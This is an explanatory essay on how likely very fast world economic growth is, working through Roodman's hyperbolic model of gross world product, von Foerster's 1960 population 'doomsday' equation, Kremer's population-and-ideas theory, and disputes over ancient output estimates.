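# How likely is very fast economic growth, and how far should long-run growth trends be trusted?

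## What counts as very high growth, and what has growth been so far?

The world economy's output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Most economists who forecast growth for the rest of this century expect it to be similar or slower. A minority of economists and AI researchers think growth could become several times faster, perhaps ten times, if machines come to do most of the work that people do now. Part of their argument is that growth sped up enormously between the time of the first farmers and the twentieth century, and could speed up again. Sceptics point out that growth in the richest countries has held steady for a century and a half.

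### What the numbers measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. That value can rise partly because prices rise, and real GDP removes this effect. In the third quarter of 2026, for instance, US GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 6.2% while real GDP grew at 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). When economists talk about growth, they nearly always mean growth in real GDP.

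Gross world product (GWP) is the same measure for the whole planet. Davidson (2021) writes it as world population times average income in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a post for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). GWP doubles if twice as many people live as well as before, or if the same number of people live twice as well, whether with more things or better ones. GDP per person captures only the gain in living standards. When the growth rates of population and output per person are small, they roughly add up, so if population grows by 1% a year and output per person by 2%, total output grows by about 3%.

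A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Someone whose credence in explosive growth is 10% would consider nine-to-one odds fair for a bet on it.

### Where forecasters set the bar

Very high growth has no agreed definition. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the long report behind that post, defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year, ten times the recent pace. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, in a draft report on AI timelines, defined "transformative AI" as AI that makes the world economy grow by roughly 20–30% a year. Other forecasters use 10% or 15%.

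The choice of threshold depends largely on its purpose. Someone asking whether AI will matter as much as the industrial revolution did would choose about 30% a year, which would be another tenfold rise in the growth rate. For a bet to be settled within a decade or two, 10% or 15% works better, because it is outside normal experience but growth might conceivably reach it in time. The threshold can also be a multiple over a period. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year on average, and one that grows tenfold in 15 years grows by 16.6%.

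Forecasts also differ in whether they are about world or national output, and about total output or output per person. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grew by 15% a year while everyone else stayed at 3%. That would be unprecedented for a large rich economy, but GWP would grow by only 6%, which meets none of the thresholds above except doubling in 15 years. Population growth adds only about a percentage point to growth in total output, which matters less at these rates but a good deal when comparing 2% with 3%, as the historical argument requires.

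How long growth lasts also matters. Official agencies publish quarterly growth as an annualised rate, which is the growth a full year of such quarters would yield, and these rates vary widely from quarter to quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts US growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. The 4.3% rate for the third quarter of 2026 means that output rose by about 1.1% in those three months. Agencies also revise their figures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 0.7% in March, but by November the figure was the 0.2% in Brown's chart. One quarter of high growth is therefore almost no evidence about the trend. One year of high growth is somewhat better evidence, although it can also come from a recovery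 after a slump.

All this makes stated probabilities hard to compare. The same person could, without contradiction, assign a probability of 20% to a single year of US growth above 10% and 2% to a decade of world growth above 30%.

### What the rates amount to

Growth compounds, since each year's increase also applies to earlier gains. An economy growing at an annual rate *g* multiplies by (1 + *g*) every year and doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

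| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,620 times |

Compounding makes the gap between 10% and 30% annual growth very large. Thirty years at 10% would multiply world output by 17, about as much as a century at 3%, while thirty years at 30% would multiply it by more than two thousand.

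Davidson illustrates a decade of such growth by imagining past technological changes happening ten times as fast. Britain and the United States electrified their factories and homes between 1880 and 1950, which would have taken seven years at that pace. The first commercial mobile phone, released in 1983, cost about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk on a ten-hour charge. By 2021, some 3.5 billion people used smartphones, a change that would have taken about four years at the faster pace. Some fields, such as fundamental physics, could continue at their present pace if other sectors made up the difference. Davidson doesn't assume that people would be better off, since that depends on how the growth affects human welfare and the planet.

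The table assumes a constant percentage growth rate. This is exponential growth, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. At 3% a year, an economy of size 100 reaches 200 after about 23 years, 400 after about 47 and 800 after about 70.

Growth is super-exponential when the percentage growth rate rises over time. Suppose an economy grows at 2% this year and the rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point every year. After 30 years, the rate is 5% and the economy is 2.8 times its original size, compared with 1.8 times under steady 2% growth. This economy eventually becomes larger than any economy growing at a constant rate, but its size is finite on every date.

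Hyperbolic growth is a more extreme form of super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises as a power of the economy's size. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 10, then 5, then 2.5, and the formula reaches infinity after 40 years. No real economy can do that, so the curve must stop describing the economy at some point before then. The dispute is over how far the curve can be followed before that happens.

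### Two records that point to different futures

The frontier is economists' term for the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest output per person, usually represented by the United States. GDP per person at the frontier has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. US GDP per person since 1870 forms a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means its percentage growth rate has been roughly constant, even through electrification, two world wars and the spread of the computer. Davidson notes that recent growth has, if anything, been a little slower.

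If that trend continued to 2100, people in rich countries would be a little over four times as rich as now. GWP would grow somewhat faster than 2%, because population is still rising and poorer countries are catching up. Davidson calls forecasts of this kind the standard story, and includes in it both a marked slowdown and a rise to, say, 4%.

The long record of world output has a quite different shape, bending ever more steeply upward on a logarithmic scale until the twentieth century. Ten thousand years ago, on the usual estimates, GWP took around 3,000 years to double. Growth was about 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, took some 6,000 years to reach 0.3%, and then reached 3% within a few hundred years. It seems to have slowed for a thousand years after 1 CE, perhaps because of the decline of Rome, before it picked up again. The early figures are very rough, and growth may have been more or less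 flat from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE, but it was certainly far slower in the ancient world than it is today.

If each tenfold rise in the growth rate comes much sooner than the last, the next rise, from 3% to 30%, should take decades. A hyperbolic curve fitted to the whole series reaches infinity around the middle of this century.

The two records differ in shape mainly because they cover different lengths of time. Growth looks steady over the last hundred-odd years but accelerates over ten thousand. The records also measure different things, output per person in a few rich countries and total world output. That explains why one has settled at 2% and the other at 3%, but not why their shapes differ, because GDP per person in the United States, England and France also accelerated over the centuries. World growth rose between 1900 and 1960 as poorer countries began to catch up, but for decades now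 it has shown no sign of heading towards 30%.

No single large economy has come close either. The fastest growth that any has sustained for a decade or more is about 10% a year. Davidson puts China's peak growth at 8% and writes that no country has ever exceeded 10%, which is wrong for single years. China's official figure for 2007 was about 14%, and Guyana's output rose by about 60% in 2022 as offshore oil came on stream. The large economies that approached 10% over longer periods did so by adopting machines and methods that richer countries had already developed, which the world as a whole could not do.

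Davidson doesn't think this settles much. An observer in 1750, when growth had never been above 0.3%, could have dismissed 3% on the same grounds, and an observer in 5000 BCE could have dismissed 0.3%. Davidson is right that growth can reach a rate far outside past experience. But both dates are chosen in hindsight, from times when growth was about to exceed its past range. Across most of those ten thousand years, someone who expected growth in the next century to be about the same as in the last would have been roughly right. Davidson also concedes that a rise to 30% by 2100 would be faster than any earlier tenfold rise in the growth rate, the fastest of which took more than 150 years.

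The latest official figures fit within the twentieth-century pattern. World output grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Times of Oman's *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026) reports an IMF forecast of 3.4% for 2027. For 2026, the IMF expects growth of 7% in India, 4.5% in China and 2.3% in the United States. The US economy grew by 2.1% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's March 2026 estimate. AI has had a modest effect so far, helping to keep world growth near its usual rate. The IMF thinks the AI boom is making up for the damage from much higher oil and gas prices.

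Davidson gives more weight to recent data when forecasting the near future, because they are newer and better, and more weight to the long-run series for later periods. That seems reasonable, but it leaves a very wide range of possible output in 2100. At 3% annual growth, world output would be about nine times today's by then. If the old acceleration resumes, growth would pass 30% a year within a few decades, and at that rate output would multiply almost fourteenfold every ten years.

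## What does a hyperbolic extrapolation predict?

Predicting when the past acceleration of growth would bring 30% growth requires an equation for that acceleration. In the usual one, the growth rate depends only on the size of the economy. This equation fits estimates for the last twelve thousand years quite well, and its curve goes to infinity in the 2040s. In 1960, three researchers fitted much the same equation to world population and found that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

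### From a growth rate to a date

Write Y for world output, t for the date and g for the growth rate. Hyperbolic growth means that

g = aY^B

where a and B are positive constants. B measures how strongly growth responds to size. B at zero gives exponential growth, and B at 1 gives the earlier example of doublings that take 20, 10 and 5 years.

The growth rate is the yearly change in output divided by output, so output rises by aY^(1+B) a year. The easiest way to see where this leads is to follow Y^(−B), a quantity that shrinks as output grows. By the chain rule, it changes each year by −BY^(−B−1) times aY^(1+B), which comes to −aB. Output has dropped out, so Y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year, and anything that falls in a straight line reaches zero on some date. Call that date T. Then

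Y^(−B) = aB(T − t)

Y = [aB(T − t)]^(−1/B)

g = aY^B = 1/(B(T − t))

Y becomes infinite when Y^(−B) reaches zero. The last line is the most useful because, in it, the growth rate depends only on B and the time left until then.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated B at 0.552 (standard error 0.049) and got a median end date of 2047. Roodman was then Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy. With B at 0.55, an economy twice as large grows about 46% faster, and each doubling takes 32% of the time left until the end date.

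| Date | Years left | Growth rate on the curve | Time to next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 7,046 | 0.03% | 2,200 years |
| 1700 | 347 | 0.5% | 110 years |
| 1900 | 147 | 1.2% | 47 years |
| 1986 | 61 | 3.0% | 19 years |
| 2019 | 28 | 6.5% | 9 years |
| 2026 | 21 | 8.7% | 7 years |
| 2037 | 10 | 18% | 3 years |
| 2041 | 6 | 30% | 2 years |
| 2046 | 1 | 182% | 4 months |

These are instantaneous growth rates. Growth over the following twelve months would be slightly higher in the early rows and enormously higher in the last.

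The figure for 5000 BCE matches the usual estimate, but the recent ones are far too high. Growth on the curve passed 3% in 1986 and reached 6.5% in 2019, when the world economy actually grew by about 3%. The curve gives almost 9% for 2026, while the IMF forecasts 3.1%. On the curve, the world economy would be 69% larger in 2026 than in 2019, compared with 23% larger after seven years of 3% growth.

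A hyperbola can fit the history of output closely and still be badly wrong about current growth, because a departure from the curve appears in the growth rate before it appears in the level. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plainer account of the same work, plots the level of output against the number of years left until 2047, with both axes logarithmic. A hyperbola is a straight line on such a chart, and the data lie close to it, with even the agricultural and industrial revolutions appearing as small deviations. Output was still near the line in 2019, but it was already growing more slowly than the curve implied. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, when the curve would have multiplied it by about 2.6. World population had earlier left its own hyperbola in the same way, first in its growth rate and then in its level.

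### Friday 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued that a larger human population might grow faster, because people can communicate and so join forces against nature. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, giving an S-shaped curve that levels off, which is roughly what happens with fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes. The paper instead let the growth rate rise as a power of population size and estimated that power from historical population data.

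They found 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed merely to copy others. The method of least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest total squared error, gave

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people. The exponent is so close to 1 that B is too, and each doubling takes about half the time left. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

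The fitted date had an error of plus or minus 5.5 years. Its central value fell in mid-November 2026, close to Friday, November 13, which was also von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), calls the exact day a joke.

Von Foerster and his co-authors took the trend seriously. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the doomsday date to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death" rather than starve, since technology had always kept up with population. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population constant, which at the time meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Rocha (2026),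 in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected social, biological or ecological limits to prevent it. That seems half right, because the original paper argues that people could control their numbers but that setting up such control would be extraordinarily difficult.

The forecast annoyed demographers. Two years later, the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in *Science* that events would prove it unreliable in record time, according to the journal's retrospective (reproduced in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month*, 2026). A comparison with United Nations estimates shows that this prediction was wrong.

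| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For three decades, world population was slightly higher than the formula predicted. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still higher in 1994, halfway between the original paper's publication and its doomsday date. Population then quickly fell behind the formula, and on the doomsday date it was a little over 8 billion.

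The population growth rate peaked much earlier, at 2.1% in 1968, as Roodman notes, and has since fallen by half. The formula predicted growth of 2.1% in 1980, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020, but the actual rate in 1980 was about 1.8%. Total population did not drop below the curve until the 1990s because it was already above the curve when growth began to slow.

The cause was the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates as countries grow rich. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The world's birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a cut of about that size, and it came mostly without the legislation and heavy taxes on larger families that they listed as possible means.

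Critics at the time objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This is true, but under the formula the doubling time doesn't fall to nine months until the spring of 2025, so the objection ruled out only the last year and a half of the curve. Population departed from the curve more than thirty years before its end, for an unrelated reason. A curve that ends in something impossible must fail before it gets there, but the impossibility gives almost no information about when.

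The economist Javier Birchenall, also writing in *Science*, calls the failure a warning against extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that early growth was roughly exponential and that the hyperbola began only around 1700, with an end date of 2030. If that is right, the pattern behind the 1960 forecast had lasted under three centuries, rather than two thousand years.

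### Adding chance to the curve

Roodman applied the idea to output, after Michael Kremer and Robin Hanson had studied population and output over even longer periods. He thought output was a better measure of the world's capacity to innovate than population. Output has also stayed closer to its old path, because rising output per person has partly offset the slowdown in population growth.

The series starts in 10,000 BCE with $1.6 billion, based on 4 million people each living on $400 a year at 1990 prices, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. It ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. For the years in between, Roodman multiplied published population estimates by Maddison's estimates of income per person. Where Maddison gave no income figure, Roodman assumed that income had risen along with population. Because the early figures are uncertain, the fit gives the oldest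 about a third as much weight as modern ones. The series leaves out estimates from before 10,000 BCE because they are even more conjectural and because language, which lets ideas spread quickly, appeared only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago.

If growth depends on the size of the economy, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and an early invention speeds up everything that follows. A smooth curve doesn't capture these effects, because it treats events such as the Black Death as errors around a fixed path. Roodman therefore built chance into the growth process itself, using mathematics that financial economists apply to asset prices. This approach also copes with the uneven gaps in the data, where the first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. Roodman hoped that it would also make infinite output possible rather than inevitable.

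The equation is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The term sY^(1+B) is the hyperbolic growth term from before, with s in place of a. The term δY represents steady losses, such as machines wearing out or people forgetting techniques. In the last term, dW is a random shock at each instant, and σ sets the typical size of the shocks, which also grow with the economy. Roodman chose this term's exact form because it makes the equation solvable, and acknowledges that the model may therefore misjudge how random history has been.

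Each run of the equation produces an alternative history. Roodman plotted twenty runs starting in 10,000 BCE. One reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, while others still have not by 5000 CE. Roodman calculated directly from the equation that the median year of explosion for such paths is 1527. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of a larger set of 10,000 runs, so real history looks like a fairly typical run, if a slightly late one.

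If the projection starts from output in 2019 instead, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. That range reflects only uncertainty about the median, and individual paths can explode earlier or later. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, so allowing for randomness does not soften the prediction.

The first year of 30% growth is more relevant to forecasting than the date of infinite output, and it comes earlier. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson reports that the model gives a 50% chance of reaching it by 2043, close to the smooth curve's date of 2041. The 80% range runs from 2034 to 2065.

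These dates depend surprisingly little on the shaky ancient figures. When Roodman cut the oldest output figures by nearly two thirds, and later ones by progressively less, the median explosion date moved from 2047 to 2050. Raising them in the same way moved it to 2043. Including three estimates from before 10,000 BCE gave 2041, or 2060 if the series also had a figure for every year after 1950 instead of one per decade. Roodman prefers the ten-yearly figures because short-term ups and downs in annual ones could make the model underestimate the strength of the trend. But his preference is mild, and the ten-yearly figures give earlier dates.

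Recent data matter much more. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median explosion date was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of ordinary growth made the predicted date sixteen years later. An alternative series by the economist Brad De Long, also ending in 2000, gave a median of 2022. The sixteen-year delay is a reason to doubt the forecast, because if the date keeps moving later almost as fast as time passes, the explosion may never happen.

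### Testing the model on its own past

Roodman also tested the model on data it had not been fitted to. For 1820, Roodman fitted the equation only to the figures up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was higher than in about 95% of the paths. Roodman ran fourteen such tests, for dates from 1600 to 2019, each time using only the earlier data.

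If the equation were right, the fourteen results would be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Instead they cluster, with growth faster than the model predicted during the industrial revolution and slower in recent decades. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the fit included the fast growth up to 1820. Three results in a row that high would occur somewhere in fourteen independent tests only about 1% of the time. The four results since 1990 are all low, and the technical paper dates the shortfall from 1960.

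The low results matter more for a forecast. Each test starts from actual output at the previous date, so one early miss cannot explain all of the low results. Decade after decade, growth was below what the equation predicts for an economy of that size.

The equation does worse on other series. When it is fitted to income per person, for the world or for France, its typical history explodes before 6600 BCE. Roodman warns that a one-variable model suits income per person less well, because growth in income per person depends on several things at once. When the equation is fitted to population, the median explosion date is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. That is a century and a half later than the date estimated in 1960, because the newer data include the fall in birth rates.

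The simulations behind the figure of 1 in 10^69 allow for the randomness of history and for imprecise estimates of the constants but, as Roodman points out in a note, not for doubt about whether the equation has the right form. Anyone who sees even a 1% chance that the equation is wrong in a way that leaves growth near its present rate should put the chance of no explosion at about 1% or more, however small the simulated figure is. The 80% range for 30% growth also leaves out this doubt, as did the 1960 paper's margin of 5.5 years either way. That margin measured how precisely the data located the end of a hyperbola that population soon stopped following.

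The form of the equation also determines much of the answer in advance. In the long run, its paths either go to infinity or shrink towards zero, so steady growth at 3% is not a possible outcome. The 1 in 10^69 is therefore the chance that a $74 trillion economy shrinks towards zero. Since that chance is negligible, explosion gets all the remaining probability.

### What an impossible forecast can mean

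A hyperbolic extrapolation predicts infinite output, which is impossible. The standard reply is that a model can be accurate within a range and useless outside it. Newton's mechanics, for example, works for cannonballs but fails near the speed of light. The 1960 formula also fails when run backwards. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, but that hardly counts against its fit to the last two thousand years. Roodman cites the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who argue that an infinity in a model is a sign that a change of regime is approaching, in which something the model could safely ignore begins to matter.

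One possible reason output would not become infinite is that inventions take time to adopt. The equation treats innovation as continuous and assumes that it spreads around the world at once. Roodman writes that this approximation may be harmless when growth is 1% a year, but perhaps not when it is 1% an hour. Allowing for delays removes the infinity, although output could still become enormous. On the straight line in Roodman's chart, GWP reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and about $31 quadrillion at the start of 2046. The impossibility of infinite output doesn't rule out growth of 30% a year, which comes some six years before the end of the curve. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible way to reach growth on that scale.

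Limited natural resources could also keep output from becoming infinite. Roodman simulated an economy with several inputs, including a stock of resources that slowly renews itself and that production uses up. The extra resources make the take-off happen about a thousand years earlier. Then the booming economy exhausts them, and output falls to zero. People in the simulation never change course, for instance by switching to cleaner energy, and Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic. Roodman uses the simulation to show that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without ending in infinite output.

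Roodman concludes that the infinities are best read as a sign of instability. Output might soar or crash, or do one and then the other, and the range of possible futures is wider than steady growth of 2% or 3% suggests. Part of the argument is theoretical. In standard growth models, constant growth almost never occurs if output feeds back into every input, including technology. Economists usually get constant growth by assuming that some input grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model.

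This argument is better than the one for 2047 because it doesn't depend on where a fitted curve ends. But the crash follows mostly from the added assumption that growth destroys a resource. World population, the one case where the hyperbola's end date has already passed, neither exploded nor collapsed. It followed the curve until about 1993, then left it without a catastrophe and kept growing, more slowly, to 8 billion.

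## Does the historical record really show smooth acceleration?

Roodman's hyperbolic curve depends on estimates of world output for times when nobody measured it. Growth has certainly been much faster since 1800 than before, but it is far less clear whether it was also speeding up over the previous ten thousand years. If it was, the cause of the acceleration had been present since the beginning of farming and might return. If growth sped up only around the industrial revolution, the curve mostly reflects that one event.

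### Where the ancient figures come from

Estimates of ancient output, including Roodman's, multiply population by income per person, and both are largely guesswork. The population figures are more reliable than the income figures, but they are still poor. Newberry (2023) writes in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* that genetic and archaeological evidence cannot yet yield reliable world totals, so researchers make educated guesses. Many rely on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that on rare occasions they had "pulled figures out of the sky". They based their population estimate for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today.

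Most later series copy or adjust earlier ones. Newberry traces the atlas's figures into the work of Kremer and Maddison and into HYDE, a database of past population and land use. McEvedy and Jones relied on work from the 1940s. The published series therefore agree closely, but De Long (1998) warns in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* that this doesn't mean that they are correct, "just that they are the same". HYDE's compilers put the possible error at 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 95% for 10,000 BCE.

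Evidence on income per person is even scarcer. De Long noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, world population grew faster as people became richer. Each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He assumed that the same relation held earlier and used it to estimate ancient incomes from ancient population growth. He also published an alternative series, closer to Maddison's approach, that holds income at subsistence until 1500.

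The choice of assumption about income can determine whether output appears to rise or fall. Between 1100 and 1300, a period that includes the Mongol conquests, world output falls by 19% in the first series and rises by 12% in the second. The choice also affects the long-run acceleration. In the first series, output grew twice as fast between 1 CE and 1500 as it had over the previous ten thousand years. In the second, it grew 1.6 times as fast, so about a third of the speed-up comes from the assumption about income. Neither series adds much information about ancient output beyond the population guesses.

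De Long's preferred series includes one more large assumption, an extra fourfold increase in output per person since 1800 to allow for goods that did not exist then. He calls the size of this adjustment somewhat arbitrary. World output grew 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with the adjustment and 59-fold without it.

### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) offered a reason why growth might have accelerated smoothly. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a world with twice as many people gets twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

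Write A for the level of technology and P for population. With a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = AP^α

where α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Output per person is A/P^(1−α). Kremer assumes, as Thomas Malthus did, that population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below, so income always returns to the same level. For A/P^(1−α) to stay constant, a 1% rise in technology must bring a rise in population of 1/(1−α)%, which is 3% if α is two thirds. Technology itself grows at the rate hP, where h measures each person's inventiveness. Therefore

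growth rate of P = hP/(1−α)

This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1, nearly the same equation that von Foerster and colleagues had fitted to population data without an economic theory.

Kremer tested whether larger populations grow faster, using 37 growth rates from population estimates spanning one million BCE, when there were perhaps 125,000 people, to 1990. Growth rises by about half a percentage point for every extra billion people, and population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth. Kremer argued that random errors in the data would hide this relation rather than create it. An undercount makes population look smaller and the growth that follows look faster, the opposite of the predicted pattern. McEvedy and Jones, whose estimates he used, also thought population levelled off after each great advance, so they are unlikely to have built a smooth acceleration into their guesses.

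However, the close fit depends heavily on recent centuries. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, population accounted for only 62% of the variation. The proportional rule fits the millennia between the start of farming and industrialization badly. On Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. The average population was about thirteen times larger in the later period, so the rule implies that growth should have been about thirteen times faster, but it was only twice as fast.

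Even that doubling depends on one number, the 170 million people in Kremer's table for 1 CE. If there were 277 million, growth was equally fast before and after that date. An error of that size is within HYDE's 75% margin of error. Kremer's appendix includes an estimate of 300 million by the demographer John Durand, which would mean that growth slowed after 1 CE.

### Five regions cut off for ten thousand years

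Kremer's other test compares places instead of periods. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and nearly ended contact between five regions until Columbus's time. Kremer assumed that the regions began with similar technology and population density, so larger regions had more people. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by 1500.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Technology, as Kremer describes it |
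|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | Most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | No boomerangs, bone tools or fire-making |
| Flinders Island | Under 0.01 | 0 | Inhabitants died out after about 4,000 years |

The five places rank in the same order by technology as by land area. If size made no difference and every order were equally likely, the two rankings would match one time in 120. Without Flinders Island, which had no people left and so no technology, they would match one time in 24.

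Those odds make coincidence unlikely, but they don't show that population was the cause, because larger regions also have more climates and more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Kremer inferred the starting populations from land area, and the technology ranking is his own judgement. Some of the population figures for 1500 are doubtful too. Kremer puts Tasmania's at between 1,200 and 5,000, but one colonist in the 1830s estimated 20,000, which would make the island about ten times as densely populated as mainland Australia. Kremer cites Jared Diamond for the Tasmanian evidence, and Diamond's Discover article, *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, emphasises isolation as a cause of the different rates of progress.

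The model also predicts the order of the regions better than the size of the gaps between them. If h is set to match the Old World's population density in 1500, the model gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of the estimate. That value of h is also about six times higher than the one implied by the history of world population. Kremer thinks the starting populations may be too low, and that sub-Saharan Africa perhaps belongs in a separate category because it had little contact with the rest of the Old World.

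*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* reports that islands with small populations had simpler tools around the time of early European contact. Two earlier systematic tests, both on continental peoples, found no such link, but they lacked data on how much contact the groups had with each other.

Larger populations probably produced more technology. This supports Kremer's mechanism more than it supports the smooth curve, because the mechanism could also produce growth in jumps. For example, a larger population might have discovered farming or steam power sooner.

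### Why the data before 1500 don't settle it

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the first farmers until the twentieth century. Kremer's seven population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological series based on radiocarbon dates, in which more datable remains suggest more people. These series show bursts of growth at different times in different regions, which fits a smooth hyperbola rather poorly. But in the discussion below the post, he gave about a one-in-three chance that they are useless for deciding the question.

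Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to population data ending in 1700, and got a B between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, which is plain exponential growth. Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing the wrong value, because any B above zero takes the curve to infinity on some date. He's right, and the range includes values that would mean substantial acceleration. Garfinkel doesn't trust the data, but even if they are accurate, the range is too wide to show whether growth was speeding up before 1700.

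Kremer found a significant relation between population and growth in samples that end before the industrial revolution. But those samples start with hunter-gatherers, whose numbers grew far more slowly than farmers'. A single jump in the growth rate when farming began could produce the same result.

Garfinkel leans towards a version of the step-change view, which holds that growth moved between a few distinct rates. In this version, the pattern of growth changed over a few centuries around the industrial revolution. Yakovenko's finding that population growth was roughly exponential until about 1700 also fits this view. Garfinkel thinks most prominent economic historians hold some version of it, though they disagree about what had been holding growth back.

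One candidate is energy. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from food, animal feed and firewood, which all need land, and coal removed that limit. The historian Robert Allen argues that trade had made British wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, so inventing labour-saving machines was profitable. Industry then supported further invention, and the process spread to other countries.

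Kremer's explanation also doesn't easily account for where industrialisation began. Britain industrialised first, although China was similarly advanced and had about thirty times as many people. Kremer's partial answer is that ideas spread between countries in contact, so a country's progress needn't depend on its own population. But that doesn't explain why so many of the key inventions came from one small country.

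Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated Garfinkel in the comments, still favors smooth acceleration. He argues that growth rose gradually in the centuries after 1500, when the data are better, and that a few constant growth rates fit that period badly. A model with several steps also has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would look gradual too. Crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, also increased Old World populations during those centuries, which was arguably a one-off. Holden Karnofsky responded to Garfinkel's post in *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, and judged the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

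Davidson is more confident in the long-run acceleration. Many simple curves besides Roodman's also predict growth above 30% within a few decades when fitted to the output data, and the date Roodman's curve predicts barely moved when he altered the ancient figures. But these results are little evidence about ancient growth, because the curves' steep rise comes largely from the undisputed acceleration of the last few centuries, and errors in the ancient figures hardly affect it.

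### What the subsistence floor proves

Incomes cannot have grown at modern rates for most of history, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on any of these series. People starve if their income falls below a certain level, and had incomes grown that fast, people in the past would have been too poor to survive. The economist Benjamin Jones made this point in his review of Davidson's report, using an argument from Lant Pritchett.

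Without the adjustment for new goods, De Long puts average world income in 1800 at $722 a year, less than twice Maddison's subsistence level of $400. If income had been growing at 2% a year, it would have been at subsistence only thirty years earlier. Even if everyone lived at subsistence in 1 CE, income grew by an average of just 0.03% a year from then until 1800.

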